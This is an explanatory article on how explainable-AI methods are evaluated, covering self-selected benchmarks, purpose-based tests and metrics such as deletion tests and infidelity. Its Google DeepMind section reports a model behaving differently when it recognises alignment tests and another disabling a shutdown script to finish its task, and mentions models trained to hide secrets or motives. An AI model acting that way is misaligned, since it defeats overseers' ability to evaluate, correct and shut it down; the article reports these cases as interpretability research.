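# Testing explanations of AI models: the problem of benchmarks chosen by a method's own authors

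## Explanation methods and how papers claim success for them

Modern AI models, especially neural networks, compute their outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a model produced a particular output just by reading those numbers. An explanation method takes a model, and usually one input, and returns an account of why the model behaves as it does. Such methods belong to the field of explainable AI (XAI), which includes mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of networks. An engineer may use an explanation to find a fault, a rejected applicant may use one to contest a decision, and a safety team may use one to predict what a model will do next.

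Methods are plentiful. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, went through papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced one. Agreement on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one is much scarcer, and Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain about what authors do in its absence. Many papers that propose an explanation method, they write, share a storyline, which runs roughly like this:

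1. Machine learning models are black boxes.
2. People need explanations, for trust, transparency, debugging or something of the kind.
3. Here are a formalism, some theorems and an implementation.
4. Here are some attractive pictures or plots, and they look just as one would hope.
5. On an "arbitrary benchmark we invented", the new method explains far better than its rivals.

This storyline is a caricature. Freiesleben and König deliberately name no offenders and count no cases, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. It is still useful because it separates things that readers of such papers tend to conflate.

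A paper's opening remarks about black boxes and the need for explanations could introduce any method, including a useless one. The mathematics is more informative. A theorem can establish that the method computes a well-defined quantity, for instance that the scores of all the parts of an input add up to the model's output, without showing that the quantity is useful.

Many papers then show example pictures and offer no further evidence. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three relied on anecdotal examples alone. Suppose a model recognises cows mainly by the grass they stand on. A heatmap, which colours each region of an image by its importance, will look wrong if it correctly highlights the grass and right if it mistakenly highlights the cow. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, that a person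 facing a strange heatmap cannot tell whether the method or the model failed. The person is judging plausibility rather than faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relies on.

Benchmark results seem more objective than judging heatmaps by eye because they rank a method against named competitors using numerical scores. They also resemble the evidence that machine learning researchers trust most, since a new prediction algorithm is largely judged by whether it beats the previous best score. However, the researchers who develop an explanation method often also choose the task, metric or settings of the benchmark that ranks it. Such a self-selected test can be perfectly good, but Freiesleben and König object that authors often define the properties for which they optimise their own method, then use those properties to score other methods meant for quite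 different applications. They describe a benchmark used this way as "advertisement space".

There are also many metrics to choose from. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use one, and could only narrow them down to 41 groups. The complaint about selective evaluation is still current. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes evaluation on tasks that were not cherry-picked as still relatively uncommon, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the same field, lists results on carefully selected examples among the field's problems.

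### What the methods produce

A **feature attribution** gives each part of a model's input a number for its importance to the output. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the attribution might give income 0.5, existing debt 0.3 and postcode 0.1. Nauta and colleagues found feature attribution to be the most common type of explanation. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Integrated gradients, often used on images, starts from a neutral baseline such as an all-black picture, moves in small steps to the real one, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way.

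A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, a rejected loan applicant would have got the loan with 4,000 euros more in yearly income. The method searches for an input close to the original that the model places in the desired class.

Newer tools look inside the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, its activations. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few directions:

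activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction the SAE has learned, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current input. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for a single concept; one might be active whenever the text concerns contract law, for example. The usual training objective rewards a close reconstruction from few directions, but doesn't test whether each direction matches a single concept. A person or another model has to label the directions afterwards.

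The most recent tools describe internal activity in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a language model that takes in another model's activations and a question in plain English, then answers the question. In one trial, it had to recover a secret word from a model trained to hide it. The tool in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) needs no question. Applied to the company's Claude Opus 4.6 partway through a rhyming couplet, it described the model as planning to end on "rabbit".

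Anthropic acknowledges that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly check whether a description of it is accurate. The company therefore trains a second copy of the model to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and counts the description as good if the rebuilt version is close to the original. This closeness is a proxy metric, an easily computed score that stands in for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic found descriptions that mentioned phrases that were nowhere in the text, and it warns that similar inventions about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch.

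### Why benchmarks work for prediction

People expect benchmarks to settle such questions mostly because benchmarks have worked so well for ordinary prediction. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded grand promises about AI and needed a way to tell whether its projects were making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what is now called the Common Task Framework. Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* lists the framework's ingredients: public training data with correct labels, enrolled competitors working on the same task, and a referee who scores their entries on data they have not seen.

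MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, is the textbook case. The task is to name the digit. For a model f and n test images, the score is an average error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ the correct digit, and ℓ a rule that charges for the difference between the model's answer and the correct one. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that suffice for this number to estimate the model's error on new images of the same sort. The test images must be independent of the model, they must be independent random draws from one population, and there must be enough of them.

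In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that statistics prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet and tuned against them for years. This should have ruined the results, yet when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, the most influential image benchmark, by following the original recipe, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images but kept their order. Other researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on a deliberately different collection of images and got the same ranking. Hardt concludes that these benchmarks have reliably ranked models, but that the scores themselves are not reliable. He adds that this stability does not carry over to today's many-task benchmarks for language models.

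A benchmark can therefore be crude and still rank its competitors correctly, which should encourage anyone who wants one for explanations. But in the digit benchmark, somebody knew the correct label yᵢ for each image, and the competitors accepted that the task was to name digits. Explanations have no such label, because writing down the correct explanation of an output would require knowing how the model arrived at it, which is what the explanation method is supposed to find out. Without this correct answer, called the ground truth, authors have to invent their own rules for scoring explanations, and these rules differ.

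Researchers also don't agree on what an explanation method should do. LIME, counterfactual search and SAEs are used to answer different questions, so ranking them together needs justification. Even with ground truth, a score supports narrower conclusions than it appears to. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that it takes further conditions to get from "this model will do about as well on similar data" to a conclusion about the wider task or a decision about what to use, and that each of these steps has its own conditions.

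### Tests with people and tests without them

Without an answer key, researchers can still test whether an explanation serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted the possible tests into three levels in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and most later work uses their scheme.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests a method with real users on a real task. If a method is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the method compared with explanations written by humans, which is a demanding baseline. These tests are slow and expensive, but they measure how well the system serves its purpose.

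*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might also be given an explanation and an input and asked to predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong, or to say what change to the input would alter it. Such prediction tasks measure simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the model will do on other inputs.

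*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal score, such as the length of an explanation, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation in question. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), this level of evaluation now dominates the literature.

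Their rule for choosing among the levels is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." A formal score can prove a researcher's claim to have found a sparser model of a familiar kind, but not a claim to help doctors. The storyline breaks this rule because it starts with a human need, such as trust or debugging, and ends with a number produced without any human involvement. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026), which draws on eleven surveys of the field, describes drawing human-centred conclusions from purely technical metrics as a common failure.

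### Bad explanations, bad tests and interested parties

A suspicious benchmark win can have several things wrong with it, and critics do not always say which one they mean.

An explanation may be unfaithful to the model even if it gets the best score on every benchmark. For example, a heatmap may highlight the cow in an image when the model relies on the grass.

The test a paper uses may itself be flawed. The deletion test, a popular check on feature attributions, removes the parts of the input that the attribution rates highest, replaces them with a filler value such as black pixels, and measures how far the model's confidence falls. A steep fall is supposed to mean that the attribution found what the model relies on. Gipiškis and Kurasova describe how an unfaithful method could still score well by picking out pixels whose removal leaves a bizarre image. The model's confidence then drops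 because the image is unlike anything in its training data. The test can also give a good explanation a low score. If two features carry the same information and the test removes only one, the model can still use the other, and its confidence barely changes.

A test may be sound, but the person who chose and ran it may have wanted a particular result. The best numbers on this come from outside AI. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined pairs of methods for cleaning up one kind of genetic data. Researchers had compared each pair in the paper that introduced the newer method, and again in later papers by people who had developed neither. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons in the papers that introduced it, and 64.3 percent of the later, neutral comparisons.

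Such a gap can arise without fraud. Authors know their own method best, they look for a bug when it does badly but accept the result when a rival does badly, and they may try several variants and report the one that happened to win. An earlier survey, *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013), examined 43 papers that introduced a new classification method and compared it with others on real data. In all 43, the researchers reported that the new method did at least as well as the others.

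A win on a self-selected test is still some evidence that a method is better. The 64.3 percent rate is well above half, so the newer methods in that study were probably somewhat better on average, though by less than their authors' comparisons suggested. Buchka and colleagues also call their study illustrative, because they did not search the literature systematically and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral. Their figures don't measure the gap for explanation methods, which may be larger because an author who tests such a method often chooses the scoring rule as well as the data. Developers can nevertheless choose a good test for their own method. Anthropic tried its word-producing tool on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive, so a right answer existed, and the company had already used the same exercise to study other tools.

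These faults need different repairs. If an independent team reruns a bad test, the result is still bad, and even a flawless test does little to improve an unfaithful method. Researchers hold four different views about where to start. Freiesleben and König hold that a test must start from a purpose, and that an explanation is good if it serves that purpose. Others, including Nauta and colleagues, think explanations can be scored on general properties, such as correctness or compactness. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) checks explanations against known answers by constructing cases where the correct explanation is available in advance. And some researchers, particularly among those who study the insides of networks, believe that understanding can advance without benchmarks, through exploratory work that tries to find out what a model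 is doing before anyone decides how to score explanations of it.

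## The view that a test must start from a purpose

Freiesleben and König point out that researchers have no widely accepted definition of an explanation, so nobody can check a heatmap against one. They think that only a purpose, meaning a goal that people have in mind when they ask for an explanation, can connect a method with the world outside the paper. A method may serve several purposes, but its authors must show, or at least clearly motivate, how it serves one. If its authors cannot think of any situation in which it would help somebody, Freiesleben and König advise them to "trash the technique".

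There is good evidence that the definition is missing. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Only 11 percent of the papers formally defined what their explanations should achieve. (The model's answers are a little noisy: they matched a human reader's in 88 percent of a sample of 25.)

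The word "only" is the boldest part of the argument. A critic could object that faithfulness also ties an explanation to the world, since what a model relies on is a fact about the model. But Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that researchers test the faithfulness of heatmaps in several ways, such as randomising the model to see whether the heatmap changes, altering parts of the input, or retraining the model. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so anyone choosing among the tests needs a reason, and the obvious one is how the heatmap will be used.

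### How a purpose yields a benchmark

Since there are no known correct explanations to compare against, Freiesleben and König see two defensible options. Researchers can give up on benchmarks and evaluate explanations qualitatively, or measure how well an explanation serves its purpose, which restores "some notion of ground-truth".

Once authors have fixed a method's purpose, they have much less freedom in choosing the test. If the method is supposed to help developers debug models, the authors should study developers debugging models with it. If it is supposed to reveal properties of the process that generated the data, they can simulate a process with known properties and measure how accurately and efficiently the method recovers them. The second test needs no human participants, and Freiesleben and König reject the idea that every paper must include them.

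When a test starts from a purpose, methods built for that purpose can compete on the same metric. In the simplest case, two methods estimate the same quantity, and the more accurate one is better. A rival team that knew only the purpose should be able to work out roughly what the test would be, which is impossible for the benchmarks that Freiesleben and König call "advertisement space".

### Why one method cannot be best for everything

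Their main example is the counterfactual explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) offered it as a way to understand an automated decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. Freiesleben and König argue that these goals conflict.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a 60-year-old applicant but would have approved her if she had either earned 4,000 euros more a year or been 40. If she wants to know what she can change to get approved, which researchers call recourse, the method must leave out age because she cannot become younger. If she suspects discrimination and wants to contest the decision, she may need to see the effect of her age.

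A metric for recourse makes the conflict plain. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, define the value of a recommendation ξ as

M(ξ) = E[Follows(ξ) × Benefit(ξ)]

Here Follows is 1 if the person acts on the recommendation and 0 otherwise, Benefit is the value of acting on it, and E is the average over people and AI systems. Advice worth 1,000 euros that 60 percent of applicants follow scores 600. Advice worth 3,000 euros that 10 percent follow scores 300. "Be twenty years younger" scores zero because no one can follow it, although it could be the most useful sentence in an age discrimination complaint.

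A developer could build one program with a switch that freezes age, so recourse and contestation don't necessarily need separate algorithms. This doesn't justify a single ranking, because someone still has to know the purpose to set the switch. Averaging a recourse score with a contestation score also wouldn't help an applicant who wants only one of them.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that an explanation for contesting a decision must reflect the model's rationale, while recourse advice should be more selective and respect how the world works. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid, partly from their symptoms. A visitor might correctly learn from a counterfactual that he would have been let in without his cough. He could then take cough drops and get in while still infected. Good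 recourse advice would help him lower his actual risk of infection, for instance by getting vaccinated. They add that the two goals do not always diverge, since successfully contesting a decision can also lead to a better outcome.

Naming the purpose also lets us say where a method fails. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions based on inaccurate data. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more pessimistic. They ask whether an explanation gives people enough information to demand that the bank revoke its decision. They conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. For example, if the bank has recorded the applicant's debt as 40,000 euros instead of 4,000, a counterfactual about her income can be true of the model and still not reveal the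 mistake. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often real applicants would miss such errors.

### What is explained, and by what

Freiesleben and König also want authors to state what their method explains (the explanandum, in philosophers' terms) and what it uses to explain it (the explanans). The explanandum might be the model's prediction, the real-world fact the model is meant to predict, or some element inside the model. The explanans might be the model's inputs, the real-world quantities behind those inputs, the training data, or something inside the model.

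In the hospital example, the cough helps to explain why the model predicts an infection, but not why the visitor is infected, because the infection causes the cough. Two attribution methods could therefore give the cough very different scores and both be right, if one explains the prediction and the other explains the infection. A benchmark that ranks them together would penalise one of them for answering a different question from the benchmark's. Freiesleben and König think that many disputes over technical details, such as how a method should sample altered inputs, are really disputes about what is to be explained.

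Authors should also say how the two are connected. An SAE direction might be associated with contract law, in that it is active whenever a text concerns the topic, without affecting the model's output. Freiesleben and König regard causal explanations as more desirable than associative ones, but harder to establish. They also ask for instructions that a user could follow, covering what a high, negative or near-zero score means, how the method's settings affect it, and when another method would be better.

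### Actionable interpretability

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make a similar demand of research on the insides of neural networks. They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action is a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise, so an engineer who was going to retrain the model anyway has not acted on the explanation. Beating another interpretability tool on a score that only interpretability researchers use doesn't make work actionable either.

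Orgad and colleagues measure actionability along two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" at the low end to a specification with implementation details at the high end. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action helps.

Research on how language models store facts illustrates both dimensions. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers of these models as a memory of keys and values but recommended no particular action, so their work was low on both. Later researchers used this description to design and test methods for editing a model, which alter some of its weights to insert or correct a fact. These methods are high on both dimensions. Other papers propose a precise action that nobody has tried. Orgad and colleagues consider exploratory work like the 2021 paper essential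 and do not ask that all research be actionable at once.

Orgad and colleagues do object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with one another. If researchers use an SAE to make a model refuse harmful requests, they should compare it with a well-written prompt and with ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods.

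Their advice to researchers comes as a checklist:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify the audience, such as developers, doctors or regulators.
3. Say what decisions or interventions the findings make possible.
4. Where possible, carry out the proposed action and demonstrate its effects.
5. Test on large models and realistic data.
6. Check that the result beats standard baselines, holds up in other settings, leaves the model's other abilities intact, and is useful to the intended audience.

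An author can satisfy the first three points in a few paragraphs. The last three require experiments, and they provide most of the protection against a self-selected test. Even the early points seem to give researchers trouble. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

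Google DeepMind's interpretability team has reorganised its work along these lines. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The researchers now pick problems that they think matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and judge methods by whether they help with those problems.

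These researchers care about future models, which nobody can test yet, so they work with two goals. A "North Star" is a meaningful intermediate step towards safe AGI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. A "proxy task" is something measurable on a current model that tracks progress towards the North Star, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it. They choose the task by asking whether success on it would make them believe that they had got closer to the North Star.

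Google DeepMind applies this standard to its own research on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The team had measured progress by reconstruction error at a given number of active directions. The error fell, but the researchers could not say what a lower, nonzero error meant, or how low it had to be for the SAE to be useful.

The team learned more when it tested SAEs on specific tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE directions would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model, but they were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows any facts about a named person. Based on this evidence, the team cut back its SAE research. This is probably the best single piece of support for the purpose-first view, because the same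 people measured the same tool in two ways and only one gave them a reason to change course. However, it is one team's account of its own work, with no comparison group.

In another case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero percent for misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, largely because the model had become good at recognising them. Researchers derived a direction in its activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it, which made the model less aware that it was being evaluated. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did not beat this much simpler technique. Google DeepMind cautions that the subtracted direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts this happened but thinks researchers must check for it.

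The programme also calls for trying the simplest methods first. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals. A new explanation method for this purpose would have to offer something that reading the model's reasoning and clarifying the prompt do not.

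Proxy tasks can mislead as well. A lie detector that catches only statements like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could do well on the task without achieving the goal, and to test on different data. When the goal is understanding, the task can be a prediction that might turn out false, such as that changing the prompt in a particular way will stop a model from acting deceptively. The prediction should be about what the model does, because a claim phrased entirely in interpretability terms is weaker evidence.

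### Are there too many purposes?

If every purpose needs its own test, the results may never combine into general findings. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a large variety of goals in the field and an even larger variety of evaluation techniques. When these goals are combined with different kinds of user, model and data, each study might apply only to its own case. Researchers would lose the main advantage of a benchmark, which is that hundreds of teams can compare their results.

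Freiesleben and König would accept part of this. They never promised a general ranking, and the age example suggests that a ranking across recourse and contestation would be meaningless. Moshkovitz and colleagues also reject a single universal benchmark. But methods must still be comparable within a purpose, and that depends on whether purposes form a manageable number of groups.

Kenny and colleagues think they do. They find recent surveys converging on at least five: improving a model, teaching people something, helping them judge when to rely on an AI, recommending actions, and keeping users engaged. All five metrics have the same form:

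Mₚ(ξ) = E[φₚ after people have used explanation ξ]

The score φₚ depends on the purpose p. For model improvement it could be the accuracy of the repaired model, and for teaching it could be the learner's mark in a later quiz. Researchers rank explanations separately for each purpose and include a control group that gets no explanation. In one teaching study that Kenny and colleagues use, participants learned to make predictions about blood alcohol content. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations were right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for causal explanations and 59.0 percent for the control group. This comparison is easy to understand, and another team could add another kind of explanation to it.

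The list is incomplete, as its authors acknowledge. It covers only purposes in which a person interacts with an AI system, and contesting a decision is not one of the five. The groups are also coarse, because the ranking of methods can change between datasets even when the purpose is the same. Kenny and colleagues draw on a study of reliance in which people made judgements about two datasets, either without AI help or with AI advice and one of two kinds of explanation. Showing similar past examples worked best on both datasets, but highlighting the important features did worse than no AI help on one and better on the other.

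So a purpose makes comparison possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a result will hold for new data or new users. Finding out how widely a result holds takes more studies than most teams can run. Kenny and colleagues investigate whether AI models could stand in for human participants in early rounds of testing. Across five human studies, the rankings from 14 models had an average correlation of 0.65 with the human rankings, where 1 would mean identical order. That might be good enough to discard weak candidates before a study with people, but Kenny and colleagues do not want the models to replace such a study.

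### Convenient purposes

Requiring a purpose doesn't stop authors from choosing a flattering one, just as they can choose a flattering metric. A team can develop a method, find out what it is good at, and then announce that this was the aim. Stating a purpose is also easy. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76 percent of papers demonstrated or discussed some concrete downstream impact, but only 11 percent included a user study. Some purposes need no users, so the gap overstates the problem, but this probably doesn't explain all of it.

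Google DeepMind openly allows researchers on exploratory projects to follow their curiosity for a limited time and then choose a proxy task to fit what they have found.

A purpose still restricts authors more than a metric does, because other people have a stake in it. Developers who debug models can judge whether a debugging test resembles their work, but no comparable group can judge whether a reconstruction error of a given size is good. A purpose also brings in competing methods from outside the field. If the stated aim is to make a model refuse harmful requests, authors have no good reason to leave prompting out of the comparison. Teams do lose on purpose-based tests that they set themselves, as Google DeepMind did with SAEs.

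Choosing the task late does less harm when researchers did not use the task to search for the finding. In Google DeepMind's work on whether models recognise names, for example, the researchers used an SAE to find internal directions that responded to names the model knew facts about, or to names it did not. They showed that strengthening these directions could make the model invent answers about unknown names, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The team concedes that there are many ways to cheat at such a task, such as searching for a direction that changes how often the model says "I don't know". It finds the result interesting because the search did not involve refusals to answer. Readers can check for this independence if researchers report how they searched and what else they tried.

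An explanation can serve some purposes without being true. Kenny and colleagues include user engagement among their five purposes, and one of the studies they use asked people how likely they were to watch a film after reading various explanations of why a system had recommended it. An invented reason might do as well on this test as the real one, because the test does not measure what the recommender relied on. Freiesleben and König would dismiss an explanation that serves a morally questionable purpose, and they object to explanations designed to compel trust, but recommending a film is not obviously questionable. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that faithfulness is typically necessary for a good explanation but rarely sufficient. On that view, a test of engagement needs a separate check on whether the explanation is true of the model.

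## The view that explanations can be scored by general properties

A researcher can check whether an explanation is true of a model without involving users, by changing the input, running the model again and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Supporters of formal scores build on this, holding that good explanations share certain properties whatever people use them for, and that a computer can measure these properties.

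One attraction of this view is that general properties can be measured quickly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs, using tests intended to take no more than two hours per SAE. Running 200 user studies for the same comparison would be impractical.

Formal scores are also repeatable, since another team with the same model, data and settings should get about the same number. Human ratings are less consistent. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of a single explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background. People also tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining that explanation. Developers who judge their own system are prone to see the results they hoped for.

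The more important argument is that people with different purposes can all need a true account of what the model relies on. An engineer looking for a fault, an applicant contesting a decision and a safety team predicting a model's behaviour may want explanations of different lengths and formats, but a false account would mislead all of them. A test of faithfulness could therefore rule out bad methods before anyone recruits participants. This argument covers only purposes that depend on the truth about the model, and a method that passes the test might still be useless.

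### Four properties and how they become numbers

Authors disagree about the full list of properties, but four come up again and again: faithfulness, robustness, simplicity and agreement with human expectation.

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts. Robustness means that similar inputs get similar explanations. A tester measures it by adding a little noise to an input and calculating how much the explanation changes.

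Simplicity is the easiest property to measure. A tester can count the features whose importance exceeds some threshold, or the rules in a rule list. Some researchers use the explanation's file size, because an explanation with few important parts compresses well.

Measuring agreement with human expectation requires annotators only once, to draw a box around the cow in each picture. A program then calculates how much of the heatmap's total importance falls inside the box. This measures plausibility, so a correct heatmap of a model that relies on grass will score badly. Dembinsky and colleagues add that heatmaps can score well by highlighting the middle of every picture, where the object usually is.

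### The deletion test, step by step

The deletion test is the best-known way to score the faithfulness of a feature attribution. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, set out the procedure that most versions share. For an image, it goes like this:

1. Rank the pixels by importance, highest first, and split the ranking into groups of equal size.
2. Record the model's confidence in its answer on the intact image.
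3. Replace the pixels in the top group with a filler value, such as black or random noise, and record the confidence again.
4. Replace the next group too, keeping the first one replaced, and continue until no original pixels remain.
5. Summarise the resulting curve as a single number.

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so replacing 28 at a time takes 28 rounds. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only three rounds. The model's confidence goes from 0.98 to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 with heatmap A, and from 0.98 to 0.95, 0.85 and 0.10 with heatmap B. One common summary is the area under the curve, which we can approximate by averaging the four values. The average is 0.48 for A and 0.72 for B. A scores better because a lower area means the confidence fell sooner.

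The other common summary is a correlation between the total importance of each group and the model's outputs. The area depends only on the order in which the pixels disappear, so a heatmap could exaggerate the importance of its top pixels without changing the area. The correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores, so the two summaries can favour different heatmaps.

Testers have to choose how many pixels to remove at a time, what filler value to replace them with, how to summarise the resulting curve, and whether and how to normalise the importance scores so that different methods are comparable. Removing only a few pixels at a time makes the test slow and can trigger odd behaviour in the model, but removing large groups gives a coarse curve. The best filler value depends on the data. Black works for many photographs, but it may change nothing on a digit with a black background. Normalising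 can matter a great deal because, for example, taking absolute values moves pixels with strongly negative scores from the end of the ranking to the beginning.

With two summaries and three options for each of the other settings, there are 54 versions of the test. There are also versions that remove the least important pixels first, to check whether the heatmap has missed anything, in which case the confidence should stay high. Others start from a blank image and add pixels. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that, without ground truth, nobody can determine which settings are right, so researchers tend to rely on their own judgement and on earlier papers. In one comparison of three methods, swapping noise for blurring as the filler moved one of them from last place to first.

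### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score that takes the numbers in an attribution literally. If income has an importance of 0.5, removing income should lower the model's output by 0.5. Infidelity is the average squared error of such predictions:

INFD(φ) = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here f is the model, x is the input, φ is the list of importance scores, and I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. The explanation predicts that the output will drop by I·φ, the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its importance. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I), and E is the average over the random changes. A lower score is better.

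Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt, each coded as 1 when present and 0 when removed, and an attribution assigns them 0.5 and 0.3. Removing income lowers the model's output by 0.4, removing debt lowers it by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 0.9. The attribution predicts drops of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, so its errors are 0.1, 0 and 0.1. If the three changes are equally likely, its infidelity, which is the mean squared error, is about 0.007. An attribution that assigned zero to both features would score about 0.35.

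No pair of scores could reach zero error here, because removing both features lowers the model's output by more than the two separate drops added together. Which pair comes closest depends on how the tester chooses I. Scores of 0.4 and 0.3 are perfect if the tester only removes one feature at a time, but if the tester always removes both, any pair that adds up to 0.9 is perfect, including 0.9 for debt and 0 for income.

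Yeh and colleagues prove something similar for real methods. Several of them, including plain gradients, removing one feature at a time, and Shapley values (a rule from game theory for sharing out credit, used by the method SHAP), minimise infidelity for some choice of I. Yeh and colleagues see this as a framework that unifies existing methods, but it also means that a tester's choice of I may decide which method wins. They derive new explanations by minimising infidelity, then report that these beat existing ones on infidelity. This is a clear example of a self-selected test, though they also ran experiments with people.

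Their second score measures robustness. Maximum sensitivity is the furthest that an explanation moves when the input changes by no more than a small distance r:

SENS(φ, r) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

If one applicant's attribution is 0.5 for income and 0.3 for debt, and an almost identical applicant gets 0.1 and 0.7, the sensitivity is at least 0.57. Testers cannot try every nearby input, so they estimate the maximum from a random sample.

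An explanation that never changes has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, even though it provides no information about the input. Yeh and colleagues therefore use sensitivity together with infidelity. They show that moderately averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can lower both scores.

### Running many metrics at once

Other properties are just as easy to satisfy with a useless explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that leaves out nothing the model relies on because it highlights the whole image. This is a good reason to measure several properties together.

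Their review, from June 2025, shows which kinds of metric researchers propose most often. Of the 1,459 publications it considered, it included the 362 that proposed a metric or a new variant of one. These contain more than 400 metrics. The metrics in the largest of the 41 groups, which has 119 publications, compare explanations with a known answer or with human annotations. Another 75 publications use deletion tests or similar tests, and 51 measure the size of explanations. Eight groups contain a single publication each. Eighteen of the 41 groups directly measure faithfulness, so researchers who agree on measuring faithfulness can still disagree about an explanation's score.

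Dembinsky and colleagues also observe that metrics usually first appear in papers that propose an explanation method. If so, many metrics began as tests that researchers chose for their own methods.

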